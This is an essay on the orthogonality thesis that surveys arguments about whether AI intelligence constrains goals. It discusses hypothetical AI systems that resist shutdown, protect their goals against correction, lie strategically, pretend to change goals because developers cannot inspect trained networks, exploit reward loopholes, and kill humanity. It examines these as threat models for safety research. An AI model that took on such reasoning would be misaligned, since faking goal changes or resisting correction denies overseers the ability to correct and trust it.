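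*A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses* attributes part of the confusion about the orthogonality thesis to its name. Many people take "orthogonal" to mean "uncorrelated", so they think the thesis says that an agent's intelligence reveals nothing about its goals. Some then assume that a future superintelligence's goals will be drawn at random from all possible goals. Since hardly any of those are compatible with human survival, they conclude that disaster is almost certain. In a small poll for the post, 14 of 16 people took the thesis to imply little or no relationship between intelligence and goals. In a differently worded poll, 10 of 13 chose descriptions of the thesis as a claim only about what is possible, so it is hard to say how common the confusion is.

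This reasoning goes wrong by assuming a random draw. Yudkowsky notes that if it takes a million bits to specify a mind, there are 2^1,000,000 possible minds, and so that many chances for at least one to have some strange property. He admits that the same argument works for any property. The argument leaves out how any of these minds would come to exist. There are just as many possible computer files of a million bits, and nearly all of them are noise, but most files on an ordinary computer are not, because people made them for some purpose.

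*A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses* points out that hardly any AI developers want to wipe out the world, so if motives compatible with human life were about as easy to produce as any others, most AI systems might have them. Copying an evolved brain might also be the easiest way to build a powerful AI, which would then start out with evolved motives. The post doesn't claim that either possibility is likely, only that the orthogonality thesis gives us no reason to dismiss them.

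The orthogonality thesis refutes the belief that a sufficiently intelligent machine must be benevolent, so we can't rely on a badly designed AI to correct itself as it becomes more intelligent. But the thesis falls far short of showing that we should expect an AI to have a goal as crude as making paperclips.

### A machine that can think about ethics

Most people who reject the idea that a very intelligent machine could have a crude goal think such a machine would reflect on what it was doing and stop. Müller and Cannon develop this objection in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality* (2021). They say the usual argument that AI could cause human extinction has two premises: AI may become superintelligent and escape human control, and any level of intelligence can go with any goal.

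They claim that these premises use "intelligence" in different senses. A machine that could escape human control would need general intelligence, the ability to do practically everything that people can do. The claim that an intelligent system could have any goal is plausible only for instrumental intelligence, or skill at achieving whatever goal one has. If the premises use different senses of the word, the conclusion doesn't follow. A machine with superhuman general intelligence would also be better than we are at ethics, so it would presumably see that nobody should kill everyone to make paperclips.

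Müller and Cannon give the example of a superintelligent machine whose goal is to win at Go. People who worry about AI readily suppose that the machine will realize that it could rob a bank and bribe its opponent, that it can't win if someone switches it off, and that killing all humans would improve its chances. Müller and Cannon ask why it would never also conclude that killing everyone is bad, or that it is better to keep a promise than to break it. They call it arbitrary to assume that the machine could reach the first set of conclusions but not the second.

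Häggström (2021), in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, replies that the machine could consider these moral propositions as easily as we can. But it might not accept them. A more intelligent mind is less likely to accept a false claim, such as that the moon is made of green cheese. If "bad" means "leads to fewer wins at Go", then the claim that killing everyone is bad is also false, other things being equal. If "bad" means "contrary to the Ten Commandments", the machine can agree that killing everyone is bad and still pursue its goal, which has nothing to do with the Ten Commandments.

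Müller and Cannon also list four things a defender of the usual argument might say about such a machine: it can't reflect on its goals, it can but never does, it reflects on them but never revises them, or it revises them but fails to act on the new ones. Häggström rejects the first option because a superintelligence can think about anything we can, and the last because a goal that an agent never acts on isn't its goal. He expects a superintelligence would sometimes reflect on its final goals, though he doesn't know how often. The remaining dispute is whether reflection would lead it to revise them.

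Häggström is right that the argument for extinction doesn't need two kinds of intelligence. To overpower humanity, a machine would have to plan and predict well in every field that mattered, including predicting what people will do for moral reasons. It would need to know a lot about ethics to do this, but no premise of the argument requires it to be motivated by that knowledge.

### Why an agent would protect its goal

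To decide whether some other goal is better than its own, a machine needs a standard for comparing them. Häggström imagines a paperclip maximizer that wonders whether it should preserve ecosystems instead. It hasn't changed its goal yet, so it compares the two by how many paperclips each would lead to. If n is the number of paperclips, it will switch only if

E[n | switch] > E[n | keep]

where E stands for the average the machine expects. A machine that no longer wants paperclips will usually make fewer of them, so it keeps the goal it has.

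Yudkowsky makes the same point with a story about Gandhi. Someone offers Gandhi a pill that would make him want to kill people. He refuses because he doesn't want people to die and can see that they would if he took it. Bostrom lists protecting one's final goals among the instrumental goals that very different agents would share. He adds that this doesn't apply to instrumental goals, which an intelligent agent will change all the time as it learns.

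The same inequality determines when a machine would change its final goal. In another of Häggström's examples, a more powerful AI captures the paperclip maximizer and orders it to make ecosystem preservation its goal. If the maximizer refuses, its captor will destroy it and every paperclip it can find. If it obeys, its captor will build and maintain a heap of 10¹⁷ paperclips the size of Mount Kebnekaise, Sweden's highest mountain. The maximizer obeys because doing so results in more paperclips.

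Bostrom gives more everyday reasons for such a change. Potential partners might trust an agent only if it really valued keeping its word. Others might want it to have different goals, and reward it for changing. An agent could also have a final goal about its own motives, such as becoming compassionate, or find that some rarely used part of its goal isn't worth the resources needed to store it.

Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström (2020), in *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis*, develop the cases that involve other agents. (An AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is a machine with roughly the full range of human abilities.) Suppose an AGI promises Alice a reward if she helps it. Once she has helped, the AGI would lose something by giving her the reward and gain nothing. Alice foresees this, so she doesn't help. If the AGI could visibly change its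 utility function so that it would lose more utility by breaking its word than by giving the reward, Alice would believe the promise, and the AGI would end up better off even by its old goal.

Bargaining works in a similar way. If two agents must agree on how to split $100 or get nothing, one that would visibly find anything under $80 unbearable will probably get $80, although two such agents would get nothing. Miller and colleagues also suggest that an AGI might come to hate giving in to blackmail, so that nobody would bother to blackmail it. In another of their examples, a paperclip maximizer that expects to meet enemies changes itself so that green paperclips cause it enormous harm. Its enemies then make green paperclips to hurt it, and these count toward its original goal as much as any other paperclips.

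Perfect honesty can be a disadvantage. Suppose the AGI must defend a castle that is equally likely to be strong or weak. An attacker will leave a strong castle alone and destroy a weak one. If it can't tell which it faces, it will just raid the surrounding fields. An AGI that could never lie would announce a strong castle, so an attacker could infer from its silence that the castle was weak. If the AGI loses 100 points when the castle is destroyed and 10 when the fields are raided, it loses 50 points on average if it is known never to lie, but only 10 if everyone knows it might lie. So the best change of goal depends on what the AGI expects to face and how well it understands the game.

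Miller and colleagues therefore present these cases as counterexamples to the orthogonality thesis. A more intelligent machine would understand bargaining and threats better, so its intelligence would influence the final goal it ended up with. They limit the claim to cases where the machine expects the change to serve its old goal, cares how others treat it, and has a goal that others can at least partly observe. A machine far more powerful than everyone else doesn't have to care how they treat it and would keep its original goal. Where many equally advanced machines compete to survive, Miller and colleagues expect them to give up nearly everything they first wanted in favor of goals that win allies.

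So their examples refute only the claim that any goal can go with any level of intelligence in every environment. It may still be true that nearly every pairing of a goal with a level of intelligence is possible in some environment, which is closer to what Bostrom meant by "in principle". But the environment matters a great deal for predicting what real machines will do. In the story that opens their article, a paperclip maximizer fears that its programmers will switch it off, so it comes to care about them, and later about humanity, as much as it cares about paperclips. Much later it has to compete with thousands of other AGIs, and it keeps changing its goal until paperclips have only a small percentage of the weight.

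The machine would serve its original goal even better by only pretending to change. Miller and colleagues recognize this and expect other agents to demand evidence that is hard to fake. Developers can't just look up a trained network's goals, so a network would have trouble proving to people that its goal had changed, and so would have less reason to change it.

### Whether there are truths about what to want

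All of this assumes that a machine has no standard by which to judge its goal except the goal itself. The biologist Patrik Lindenfors challenged this assumption by asking Häggström why a supremely intelligent machine couldn't look beyond its narrow interest in paperclips and see that ecosystems are worth more by some more fundamental measure. Häggström answered that such a machine's final goal would never have been just to make paperclips, but something like making paperclips until it found something worthier to do. He admits that this answer is a little circular, because it assumes that a final goal like making paperclips can be stable.

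Moral realists believe that some things are right or wrong whatever anyone thinks about them. Many of them expect a superior mind to discover what is worth wanting. Häggström points out that intelligence would guarantee good goals only if moral facts exist, any sufficiently intelligent agent can learn them, and anyone who learns them is moved to act on them. He calls this combination the "Moral Realism Tall Order", and philosophers disagree about every part of it. Someone who gave each part an even chance, assuming the parts before it, would give the whole combination one chance in eight.

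The claim that moral knowledge always motivates is the hardest to believe. Yudkowsky argues that a paperclip maximizer doesn't have to dispute any moral truth. It calculates which action would lead to the most paperclips, which is a question of fact, without considering which action would be best. It could predict exactly what the wisest philosopher would say about its conduct. Even if it doesn't truly understand goodness, as a realist may insist, its predictions needn't be any worse or its factories less efficient. Bostrom similarly argues that even if everyone who fully grasped the moral facts would act on them, a machine might plan superbly without the faculty needed to grasp them fully.

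The comparison with calculus fails because a machine has a reason to correct its mathematics whatever its goal is, while indifference to morality wouldn't make it any worse at producing paperclips. If it gets its sums wrong, the bridges it builds will fall down. A mind that reasons well about everything else would probably reason well about ethics too, but it might not act on its conclusions, just as people often agree that they ought to do something and then don't do it. A realist can call that weakness of will and say that a fully rational machine wouldn't suffer from it. But "fully rational" then means more than being good at prediction and planning, and the realist still has to show that a machine good at those two things would also do what it concludes it ought to do.

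Both sides may also be partly right. The researcher Stuart Armstrong suggested to Häggström that we picture a machine's goal as a point that may move as the machine reflects. The point could stop almost anywhere if the orthogonality thesis is right, but in only one place if the Tall Order is true. There could instead be a moderate number of stopping places, in which case the machine's starting goal would help determine where it ended up.

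Reflection could favor crude goals over humane ones. According to Yudkowsky, who cautions that he may have the quote wrong, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano thinks there is a significant probability that only certain goals survive reflection in powerful machines with limited computing power. Human-friendly goals might not be among them. For example, a machine that retrains itself may be able to check its work only against its own sensory data, and then only goals about sensory data would last.

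### Learning a goal by reasoning

Petersen tries to argue from intelligence to ethics without relying on moral facts. He starts by claiming that nobody can write out a complex goal in advance, so a machine has to learn it. But learning requires a standard of correctness. If the machine corrects its final goal by some further standard, that standard was its real final goal. Without one, any change to the goal is arbitrary, and the machine hasn't learned anything. Petersen calls this "Hume's dilemma".

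His solution is coherence, which means fitting one's beliefs and goals into a consistent whole and treating all of them as open to revision. He thinks this standard is substantial enough to guide reasoning but too formal to count as a goal. When Ebenezer Scrooge comes to prefer good cheer to money, we feel that he has learned something rather than just changed his tastes.

Petersen then argues that a coherent agent has to cooperate with its future selves. He borrows an example from the philosopher Sharon Street, in which a woman named Hortense, like Parfit's man, is indifferent to pain on future Tuesdays. She schedules surgery for a Tuesday without a proper anesthetic to save a little money. But she knows that when Tuesday comes she will be horrified and cancel, so she may have to hire thugs to drag her to the hospital. Someone who has to work against her future self every week doesn't seem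 to be an impeccable planner, which casts doubt on Bostrom's use of Parfit's example.

A machine's future selves are hard to tell apart from other programs that carry on its goals, because software is so easy to copy and alter. Petersen infers that a paperclip maximizer would regard all of these programs as its successors and, by the same reasoning, its human designers as its predecessors. It would have to consider what the designers had wanted to find out exactly what its goal was. There is no sharp line between their goals and everyone else's either, so it would look for a coherent way to combine everyone's goals. Petersen thinks that this plausibly is ethical reasoning. The machine would therefore leave people alive and make paperclips that were useful to them.

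Hortense's trouble comes from a preference that reverses when Tuesday arrives, so her case doesn't carry over to a paperclip maximizer, whose goal stays the same. Petersen also concedes that coherence alone may not make an agent good, citing the philosopher Allan Gibbard's example of a coherent Caligula who tries to maximize suffering. So his argument depends heavily on a weak step, the one from successors to predecessors. A machine has a reason to care about its successors because they will pursue its goal, but it doesn't follow that it should adopt the goals of whatever produced it. Natural selection produced us, but people who use contraception don't feel obliged to work out what it selected for.

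The argument is better suited to a machine that is unsure of its own goal and treats its designers' intentions as evidence about it. Such a machine might try to work out what the paperclips were for. But engineers would have to build it to reason that way, since intelligence alone wouldn't guarantee it. Petersen himself puts the chance that superintelligences will automatically be ethical at about 30%, and he makes an exception for machines whose goals are so simple that they don't have to learn them, which covers many of the crude goals under debate.

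Training raises a difficulty for both Petersen and his opponents. Developers adjust a network's parameters by scoring its behavior, so the network could acquire a goal without ever reasoning about what its goal should be. In that case, the ethical reflection Petersen describes might never begin. But the argument that agents protect their goals is also about an agent that knows what it wants and can foresee how a change would affect it. Bostrom observes that people often seem happy to let their values drift, perhaps because they don't know exactly what those values are. The goals of a network that didn't know what it wanted might drift in the same way, changing a great deal as it became more capable without it ever deciding to change them.

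## Whether greater intelligence brings more complex goals

If a network's goals change as it becomes more capable, they might change in a predictable direction. Many people who find the paperclip story silly would accept that a brilliant paperclip maximizer is possible, but they think it would be very unusual because minds tend to want more complex things as they become more intelligent. We can call this the sophistication argument.

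It is a claim about a tendency, so describing one possible paperclip maximizer doesn't refute it, any more than one tall jockey refutes the claim that jockeys are short. In symbols, the claim is that

E[K(goal) | intelligence = s] increases with s

where E is an average over the agents that are likely to exist, and K(goal) is the description length of an agent's final goal in terms of its own ontology. The orthogonality thesis leaves room for such a tendency, because Bostrom argued, as *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses* points out, only against a very strong relationship between intelligence and motivation.

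People defend the sophistication argument by pointing to animals, to the richer concepts of an intelligent mind, to the difficulty of separating beliefs from values, or to competition between agents. Some of these arguments, even if they work, support a different conclusion from the one their defenders want.

### The series of animals

Goals seem to become more complex as intelligence increases, so it is natural to expect a superintelligence to have more complex goals than humans do. A paramecium, a single-celled organism, swims toward food and away from harm. A dog wants food too, but also company, walks and its favorite chair. A person may want all of these and also want to prove a theorem that hardly anyone else can state.

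One objection is that many of the extra wants are only means to other ends. The dog sits by the door because walks start there, and the mathematician may want the theorem for the sake of a job. If we counted wants like these, a paperclip maximizer would also have complex goals.

But this can't be the whole explanation, because people clearly have many final goals. *The Standard Analogy* gives the example of parental love. Natural selection produced it because it helped people pass on their genes, but people in industrial societies have more ways to put their loved ones' well-being first without spreading any genes. Parents who adopt a child don't love the child as a means to something else. So the first part of the argument still holds. People probably do have more final goals than dogs, and dogs more than paramecia, if paramecia have goals at all.

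It is much less clear that intelligence is the cause. In *The Evolutionary Origin of Values*, the cyberneticist Francis Heylighen (2026) gives an evolutionary explanation. Natural selection kills animals that make bad choices, or at least leaves them without offspring. An animal does better if something inside it rejects the bad choice first. For example, a bitter taste makes it spit out a berry that might be poisonous. Heylighen calls such mechanisms "vicarious selectors", a term from the psychologist Donald Campbell, because they stand in for natural selection.

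Each of these stand-ins is sometimes wrong, since some sweet fruit is poisonous. Evolution therefore kept adding more, and the later ones tend to help animals anticipate events further ahead. Pain makes an animal pull back from a thorn, while a more advanced animal sees the thorn bush, imagines the pain and walks around it. *Are humans misaligned with evolution?* argues that, as a result, a human brain aims at a stand-in for reproductive success that varies from person to person and is far more complex than any simple function.

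If this is right, animals' goals became complex as evolution added one fix after another. The complexity of an animal's goals should then depend on how many ways its ancestors could die or fail to breed, and only indirectly on how well the animal plans. Heylighen's list of vicarious selectors includes the immune system, the hormones that monitor hydration and the reflexes that keep a body upright, none of which plans.

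He also says that values and intelligence grew together in evolution because both helped animals survive. That is probably true of animals, but it tells us little about machines, because developers can make a machine more intelligent without repeating that evolutionary history. The animals in the series also belong to one family tree, so they are closer to a single observation than to several independent ones.

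The best reply is that human goals have kept expanding without much help from genes, as *No Strong Orthogonality From Selection Pressure*, a 2026 essay, points out. Our ancestors evolved a liking for status and for exploring the next valley, and those drives have since led to rockets, Antarctic expeditions, abstract mathematics and "people ruining their lives over chess". An alien watching a rocket launch would not guess that the creatures behind it evolved to store calories and find mates. The essay concludes that general intelligence changes the drives it starts from.

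Greater intelligence does sometimes come with more complex final goals. For example, a child who learns chess to please her father may end up loving chess for its own sake. But the cause seems to be how brains learn, which is partly by coming to like whatever regularly accompanies something they already like. A machine that learns in the same way might also acquire many final goals. Another machine could keep its final goal separate from its estimates of what leads to it, and would then have no reason to acquire others, however intelligent it became.

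Culture may also make goals more complex. People a thousand years ago were presumably about as intelligent as we are, but they had no rockets to dream about. Human goals have since become more varied because there are more things to want.

### Richer concepts

Another version of the sophistication argument comes from a critique of the orthogonality thesis based on semiotics, the study of signs. According to the critique, a final goal has to be a sign inside the agent, and a sign gets its meaning from its relations to other signs. A more intelligent agent has more signs and more relations between them, so its goal must have a more complex meaning.

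Suppose an agent learns to find yellow cheese in one set of video-game mazes, and then chases yellow objects in another set where the cheese is white. On the semiotic account, it has linked a sign for yellow to a sign for a high score. Now suppose the agent becomes superintelligent and works out that the maze is a program on somebody's computer, and that it can get yellow cheese only if someone builds a maze that contains some. Its idea of the cheese is now connected with computers and programmers, which mean nothing to a less intelligent agent. Some defenders of the critique conclude that a very intelligent agent can't have a very simple goal, because the goal has to fit with everything else it knows.

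Most of what the agent has learned in this story belongs to its plan. It still wants yellow cheese, and now it knows where yellow cheese comes from. The critique also proves too much. If everything a person knows about a thing is part of what it means to want it, then studying chemistry makes all your wishes more complicated, including your wish for a gold ring or a glass of water. That's true in a sense, but people mean something else when they say a superintelligence wouldn't want something as crude as paperclips.

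Description length allows us to check how much a larger set of concepts really adds. If an agent has N concepts and its goal is to maximize one of them, picking out that concept takes about

log₂ N bits

An agent with 1,000 concepts needs about 10 bits to specify a goal that uses one of them, such as making paperclips, and an agent with a billion concepts needs about 30. The extra 20 bits amount to less than three typed characters. A goal that combines fifty concepts would grow from about 500 bits to about 1,500. So the semiotic critique is correct that goals tend to need longer codes in a larger model of the world. But the codes for crude and elaborate goals grow by the same factor, and the paperclip goal is still one-fiftieth as long as the fifty-concept goal.

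Another reply is to measure the complexity of goals in a fixed outside language, such as English. People who worry about safety care about how people would describe a goal, not how it is connected inside the machine. In English, the simple agent and the superintelligent agent both want yellow cheese, although the superintelligent agent has a much richer conception of it.

One difficulty with this reply is that the agent's behavior in the first set of mazes fits both "it wants to win" and "it wants to be near yellow pixels", and an outside observer can choose between them only by making assumptions about what agents are like. English may also have no word for what a very intelligent machine wants. We might then need many pages to describe a goal that was simple for the machine, and we would mistake an unfamiliar concept for a sophisticated goal.

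Defenders of the semiotic critique sometimes measure intelligence by the "order" of the signs an agent can hold in memory. A first-order sign stands for something in the world, and a higher-order sign relates other signs. But a sign's order depends on how we define the sign. For example, mathematicians can take real numbers as basic objects or construct them out of fractions. Similarly, we can define "A is the same as B" directly, or as "A and B have all their properties in common". So the order of the sign for a goal doesn't reliably measure the goal's complexity.

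### Beliefs and values that may not come apart

The reply that the superintelligent agent still wants the same cheese assumes that minds divide into beliefs, which improve as the agent learns, and values, which stay the same. Jessica Taylor, an AI researcher, rejects this assumption and calls her alternative the obliqueness thesis.

Under the strong form of orthogonality, greater intelligence doesn't change an agent's goals. If goals were instead "diagonal" on Bostrom's graph of intelligence and goals, all agents would tend toward the same goal as they became more intelligent. Taylor thinks greater intelligence does change an agent's goals, often in predictable ways, but doesn't lead all agents to the same ones. She guesses that goals are about three degrees from fully diagonal, though she admits she isn't sure what that number means.

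Her argument from ontology is probably the best known. An agent states its goal in terms of what it thinks exists, and intelligent agents revise their views about what exists. Early chemists believed in phlogiston, a substance they thought escaped from burning things. If an agent whose goal was to collect phlogiston learned about oxygen, it would have to give up the goal or decide what in the new chemistry was closest to the old idea. In either case, its intelligence would have affected its goal.

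The obvious repair is a translation. Let f be a rule that takes a state of the world in the new ontology and returns the matching state in the old one. The agent can then keep its old utility function by applying it to the translated state:

U_new(state) = U_old(f(state))

Taylor doesn't think anyone has found a satisfactory way to choose f. The old ontology may not determine which choice is right. Jade, for example, turned out to be two different minerals, and if a machine had been built to collect jade before anyone knew this, its goal would not specify whether both count. She thinks paperclips are a natural thing to care about at roughly the human level of intelligence, but that at higher levels they become an awkward category that an agent would have to make a special effort to preserve.

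This is a good argument against assuming that any goal survives any amount of learning. It is weaker when applied to paperclips, because the concept of a paperclip, unlike that of phlogiston, stays useful as physics advances. Physicists discovered that objects are mostly empty space, and they still count paperclips the way everyone else does. A machine that deals with offices and the people in them will need the concept anyway, so keeping it might take little extra effort.

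Nor does the argument establish that goals become more complex. The translated goal satisfies

K(U_new) ≤ K(U_old) + K(f) + a constant

so an agent that keeps its old goal by means of a long translation may end up with a more complex goal. But the agent might instead drop the translation and adopt whichever short goal in the new ontology seems nearest, and then its goal could become simpler. Taylor's argument predicts that the goal will change, without telling us which of these will happen.

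Some of her other arguments suggest that reflection makes values more regular. She observes that people who think hard about their values notice when they treat similar cases differently, and tend to stop. Someone may believe they are the same person as yesterday because they are made of the same atoms, and give this up after learning that atoms of a given kind are interchangeable. Someone else may find that they turn down favorable bets so consistently that no sensible utility function could explain it.

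Parfit imagined a man who doesn't care about pain on future Tuesdays. A description of what he wants has to include the exception for Tuesdays. If he reflected, noticed that Tuesdays aren't special, and dropped the exception, the description would become shorter. So if intelligence makes agents notice symmetries and respect them, it should make many goals simpler. It would not change the goal of a paperclip maximizer, which already treats every paperclip alike.

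Taylor's argument from consistency has a similar result. An unintelligent agent can't calculate expected utilities in a complicated world, so its preferences will be muddled. An intelligent agent has a reason to make its preferences consistent. If it prefers tea to coffee, coffee to milk and milk to tea, and will pay a cent for each swap it likes, a trader can keep swapping with it until it has no money left. We should therefore expect preferences to be more orderly in more intelligent agents, which is a correlation between intelligence and values. But orderly preferences can still be simple, since a paperclip maximizer has a simple goal and its utility function is about as orderly as one can be.

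A more abstract argument is that beliefs and values can substitute for each other. An agent that maximizes expected utility picks the action a for which the sum of

P(w) × U(a, w)

over all possible worlds w is highest, where P(w) is the probability it gives to w. If we multiply some of the probabilities by a factor and divide the matching utilities by the same factor, the products don't change. Suppose one person thinks a storm is as likely as not, and scores a boat trip at 9 if the weather is calm and −10 if there is a storm. Another puts the chance of a storm at only one in ten, but scores the calm trip at 5 and the storm at −50. For both of them the trip is worth 4.5 − 5 = −0.5, so both stay at home, and nobody could tell from that choice whether they differ in their beliefs or their values. Taylor infers that since intelligence certainly changes beliefs, it would be odd if it left values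 alone.

She considers this one of her weaker arguments. The example shows that an observer can't always separate beliefs from values, but the two people in it do differ, and asking them about the weather forecast would show how. Similarly, a machine could store its probabilities and utilities separately even if nobody could tell them apart by watching it.

Her better model is logical induction, an algorithm that assigns probabilities to mathematical statements. It runs a betting market among a growing collection of programs and pays out on the bets as a theorem prover produces results. Some statements can't be proved or disproved, and the algorithm can settle on almost any probability for them, much as agents might differ forever in what they value. But even those probabilities change along the way to fit the algorithm's other beliefs. The algorithm doesn't divide neatly into a part that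 learns and a part that stays fixed.

So at least one good model of reasoning doesn't separate beliefs from values in the way the strong form of orthogonality suggests. Human brains don't seem to either, since talking and thinking about morality can change what people want. The formulas for ideal agents do keep the two separate, but Taylor argues that they avoid the problem by assuming unlimited computing power. Real minds have to take shortcuts, which may mix beliefs with values. It is an open question whether developers will build minds that keep them separate.

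### Machinery that goals and intelligence share

Taylor's remaining argument is easiest to see with the strong form's sum, in which an agent's description length is the length of its intelligence plus the length of its goal. The sum is too large if the two have something in common. A machine that thinks by looking for algebraic patterns already has a way to represent such patterns, so a goal about them would need little extra description. The corrected sum is

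K(agent) ≈ K(intelligence) + K(goal) − I(intelligence : goal) + a constant

where I, the mutual information, is the number of bits that the intelligence and the goal share. If shorter agents are more likely to arise, then goals with a lot of mutual information are more likely too. On the usual assumption that each extra bit halves the probability, a goal that saves 100 bits becomes 2¹⁰⁰ times as likely, or about a million million million million million times.

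That number isn't a realistic estimate, because training doesn't choose programs at random according to their length. But the direction is plausible. Some combinations of intelligence and goal are more natural than others, and this alone contradicts the strong form of orthogonality if we read it as a claim about likelihood.

The subtracted term helps complex goals more than simple ones, because complex goals contain more information that the model may already have. Suppose, using invented numbers, that human values would take 10,000 bits to describe from nothing, but a model that has learned from human writing already contains 9,900 of them. Suppose also that the goal of making paperclips would take 2,000 bits, of which the model already contains 1,980. Adding human values then takes 100 bits and adding the paperclip goal takes 20. The gap has shrunk from 8,000 bits to 80, but the paperclip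 goal still takes fewer bits to add.

The order could reverse if the simple goal were about something the model had no concept of. Mutual information therefore favors goals close to what a mind already contains, whether they are simple or complex. This is mildly encouraging if a machine has learned mostly from people. It is also a reason to look at what the machine has learned from rather than how intelligent it is.

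Even if obliqueness is true, it still matters which mind developers build, unless all very intelligent minds end up wanting the same things and people would approve of those things.

### What competition would favor

The British philosopher Nick Land goes further than Taylor. In an essay quoted in *Of Machines and Monkeys*, he describes the orthogonality thesis as the claim that values are "transcendent in relation to intelligence", meaning that they come from outside it. Land thinks that some values come from intelligence itself. He points to the computer scientist Steve Omohundro's list of basic AI drives, which includes self-preservation and acquiring resources. Most writers on AI risk treat these as instrumental goals, but Land thinks any advanced intelligence pursues them for their own sake.

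*No Strong Orthogonality From Selection Pressure* argues that we shouldn't expect an AI that keeps improving itself to stay devoted to a simple goal it happened to pick up in training. When agents compete in a complicated world, the paper argues, those that value intelligence, open options and a better understanding of the world should have an advantage over those that don't. The paper still accepts that strange minds are possible and that a machine could understand human morality perfectly without caring about it.

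The argument is that a simple goal is hard to maintain. A paperclip maximizer has to keep its concept of a paperclip intact as its understanding of physics changes, and keep pursuing paperclips after learning that the goal is an accident of training. It has to resist changes to its motives that would make it more adaptable. It also has to fight off rivals without these burdens.

Even a small drain on resources would matter if the competition went on for long enough. Suppose two machines double their resources every year, but one then uses up half a percent of its resources maintaining its goal. After a century it will have about 60% as much as its rival, and after a thousand years less than 1%.

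A paperclip maximizer might be at almost no disadvantage against a rival that values intelligence for its own sake, because it doesn't have to think about paperclips while the two compete. It can pursue knowledge and resources just as its rival does, and store the definition of a paperclip until the competition is over. The essay accepts that a machine can pursue intelligence as a means, but objects that one clever plan isn't enough, because the machine's motives have to hold up through many rounds of reflection and surprise. That is a fair objection, but the rival has the same problem. Its definition of intelligence has to survive the same surprises, and people have found intelligence much harder to define than paperclips.

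A machine that valued intelligence for its own sake would have one advantage over a paperclip maximizer. It could accept almost any successor that was more intelligent, whatever else that successor wanted, so it could experiment more freely and might improve faster. A paperclip maximizer would have to make sure that its successor still wanted paperclips, and might have to reject an excellent design because it couldn't tell. The advantage would disappear if machines learned to copy their goals reliably.

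It is also doubtful that competition always rewards intelligence. A commenter on the essay objects that ants are enormously successful because they fit their surroundings well, and that a world where small programs can copy themselves using almost no resources might favor huge swarms of fast, varied programs that aren't very clever. The author answers that ants aren't competing to rule the universe, and that people could change the ants' environment faster than the ants could adapt. This may be true of ants, but it is less obviously true of software, which can change much faster. If the swarms won, the future would belong to agents with the very simple goal of spreading.

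The hardest case for the selection argument is an AI with a crude goal that gets far enough ahead early on to stop any rival from ever appearing. Selection needs competitors, and there would be none. The author calls this "the real crux" and gives two answers. The first is that staying in control is a very difficult intellectual task. The AI would need to watch for new threats, repair itself and police its own descendants, so it would have to stay intelligent. The second is that such an AI would be contradictory, able to conquer the world but unable to notice that its goal is a leftover from training.

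Neither answer is convincing. A winner that needs intelligence to stay in control can keep using it without valuing it for its own sake, as it did while gaining control. It may also understand where its goal came from and still keep it, just as parents can read about the evolution of parental love without loving their children any less. Learning that a goal has an accidental origin gives an agent a reason to drop the goal only if it already cares about having goals with better origins. The most serious threat to the winner's goal is probably mistakes it makes when copying and repairing itself, which could accumulate over a very long time, but a machine that cared about its goal would work hard to prevent them.

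The selection argument is about which machines win over many generations, but a machine with a simple goal would have to keep it only long enough to kill everyone, which might not be long. The author grants much of this, and says the argument would be far less comforting if one machine locked in a simple goal before selection had time to work. The author also believes that most near-term danger comes from brittle, unreflective systems with access to laboratories, money and computer networks.

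Even if the argument succeeds, it doesn't imply complex goals in the sense of goals that take longer to describe. "Become more intelligent" is about as short as "make more paperclips". It would lead to far more varied behavior, which many people would find more impressive, but the goal itself could be just as simple. The author also says explicitly that the argument doesn't imply any love for humans, and that a real superintelligence may be completely indifferent to whether we survive. It would use the stars to become more capable instead of turning them into paperclips, but people would be in the way in either case.

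The author lists several findings that would count against the view, including that very capable models keep their literal training targets through large changes in ontology, that machines which modify themselves tend to protect whatever goals they started with, and that in complex environments, agents with narrow goals regularly beat agents that seek intelligence. These are sensible tests, and researchers could try small versions of them well before anyone builds a superintelligence.

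A more hopeful argument, from *beliefs are chosen to serve goals*, is that goals and beliefs evolve together under selection pressure. This would rule out the many imaginable agents that a process such as evolution couldn't produce, and would make alignment look easier. Heylighen is optimistic for a related reason. He argues that people keep the AI systems they find useful, and that this selection makes AI submissive and inclined to flatter its users. It doesn't produce a desire for power, because AI systems haven't had to compete for food or rank as our ancestors did.

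Heylighen and the Landians disagree mainly about who does the selecting. As long as people decide which systems to train and run, systems that displease them will tend to disappear. If systems could pay for their own computers and make their own copies, their survival would depend less on pleasing people and more on gaining resources. Each account could therefore be right about a different period.

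### Evolved minds and trained ones

Heylighen also argues that evolved "intelligence is inherently value-laden". Animals evolved eyes that pick out dangers and opportunities and ignore most of the background. They don't first form a neutral picture of the world and then judge it by their values. What an animal learns depends on what it needs, so its knowledge and values developed as parts of the same system.

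Heylighen thinks that any mind needs something like this, because there is too much to consider. A chess player has about 30 possible moves at each turn and a game lasts about 60 turns, so there are about

30⁶⁰ ≈ 4 × 10⁸⁸

possible sequences, more than any computer could examine. A chatbot that writes a 500-word answer from a vocabulary of 10,000 words has 10²⁰⁰⁰ possible answers to choose from. In AI this difficulty is known as the frame problem. Living things avoid it because their many values tell them what is relevant. A machine that cared only about paperclips would have no such filter, according to Heylighen. If it set out to remove every obstacle to making paperclips, it would have to consider hurricanes, rust, termites, nesting birds and every human being, along with all the ways in which its solutions might interfere with one another. He concludes that a machine obsessed with one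 goal could never become capable enough to exterminate humanity.

His own example of chess suggests that this goes too far. Chess programs face the same 4 × 10⁸⁸ sequences and easily beat the best human players by using learned estimates of which positions are promising. Those estimates are extremely detailed, but they all serve the single final goal of winning. An intelligent mind needs a great many rules for deciding which things deserve its attention, but it doesn't have to value any of those things for their own sake.

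Heylighen could answer that chess is a closed world with clear results, and he says that computing power helps much more with well-structured problems than with open ones. That is a reason to think a machine with a single goal would be hard to train from scratch in the real world. But a person with one overwhelming ambition relies on common sense they picked up for other reasons, and a machine could likewise use what it had learned from human writing.

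The claim about evolved minds doesn't carry over directly to trained ones. On Heylighen's own account, language models have no body to maintain and no inner drive to keep themselves going. They have "acquired preferences" but not the inherent values of a living thing. His separate argument for language models is that most authors write what their readers will find acceptable, so a model trained to predict their writing learns their values along with their facts. Given the words "killing innocent people is", it will continue with a condemnation, because approval would be very improbable. Heylighen infers that the orthogonality thesis doesn't apply to language models.

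The training text probably gives a model a detailed grasp of human values and a strong tendency to express them. But the same text includes crime novels, war memoirs and the speeches of tyrants, which the model must also predict. It learns which values people express in which circumstances. Developers also reward models for completing tasks, and Heylighen himself describes how systems trained this way find loopholes in the measure of success. Such training can reinforce steps that no author in the training text would have recommended.

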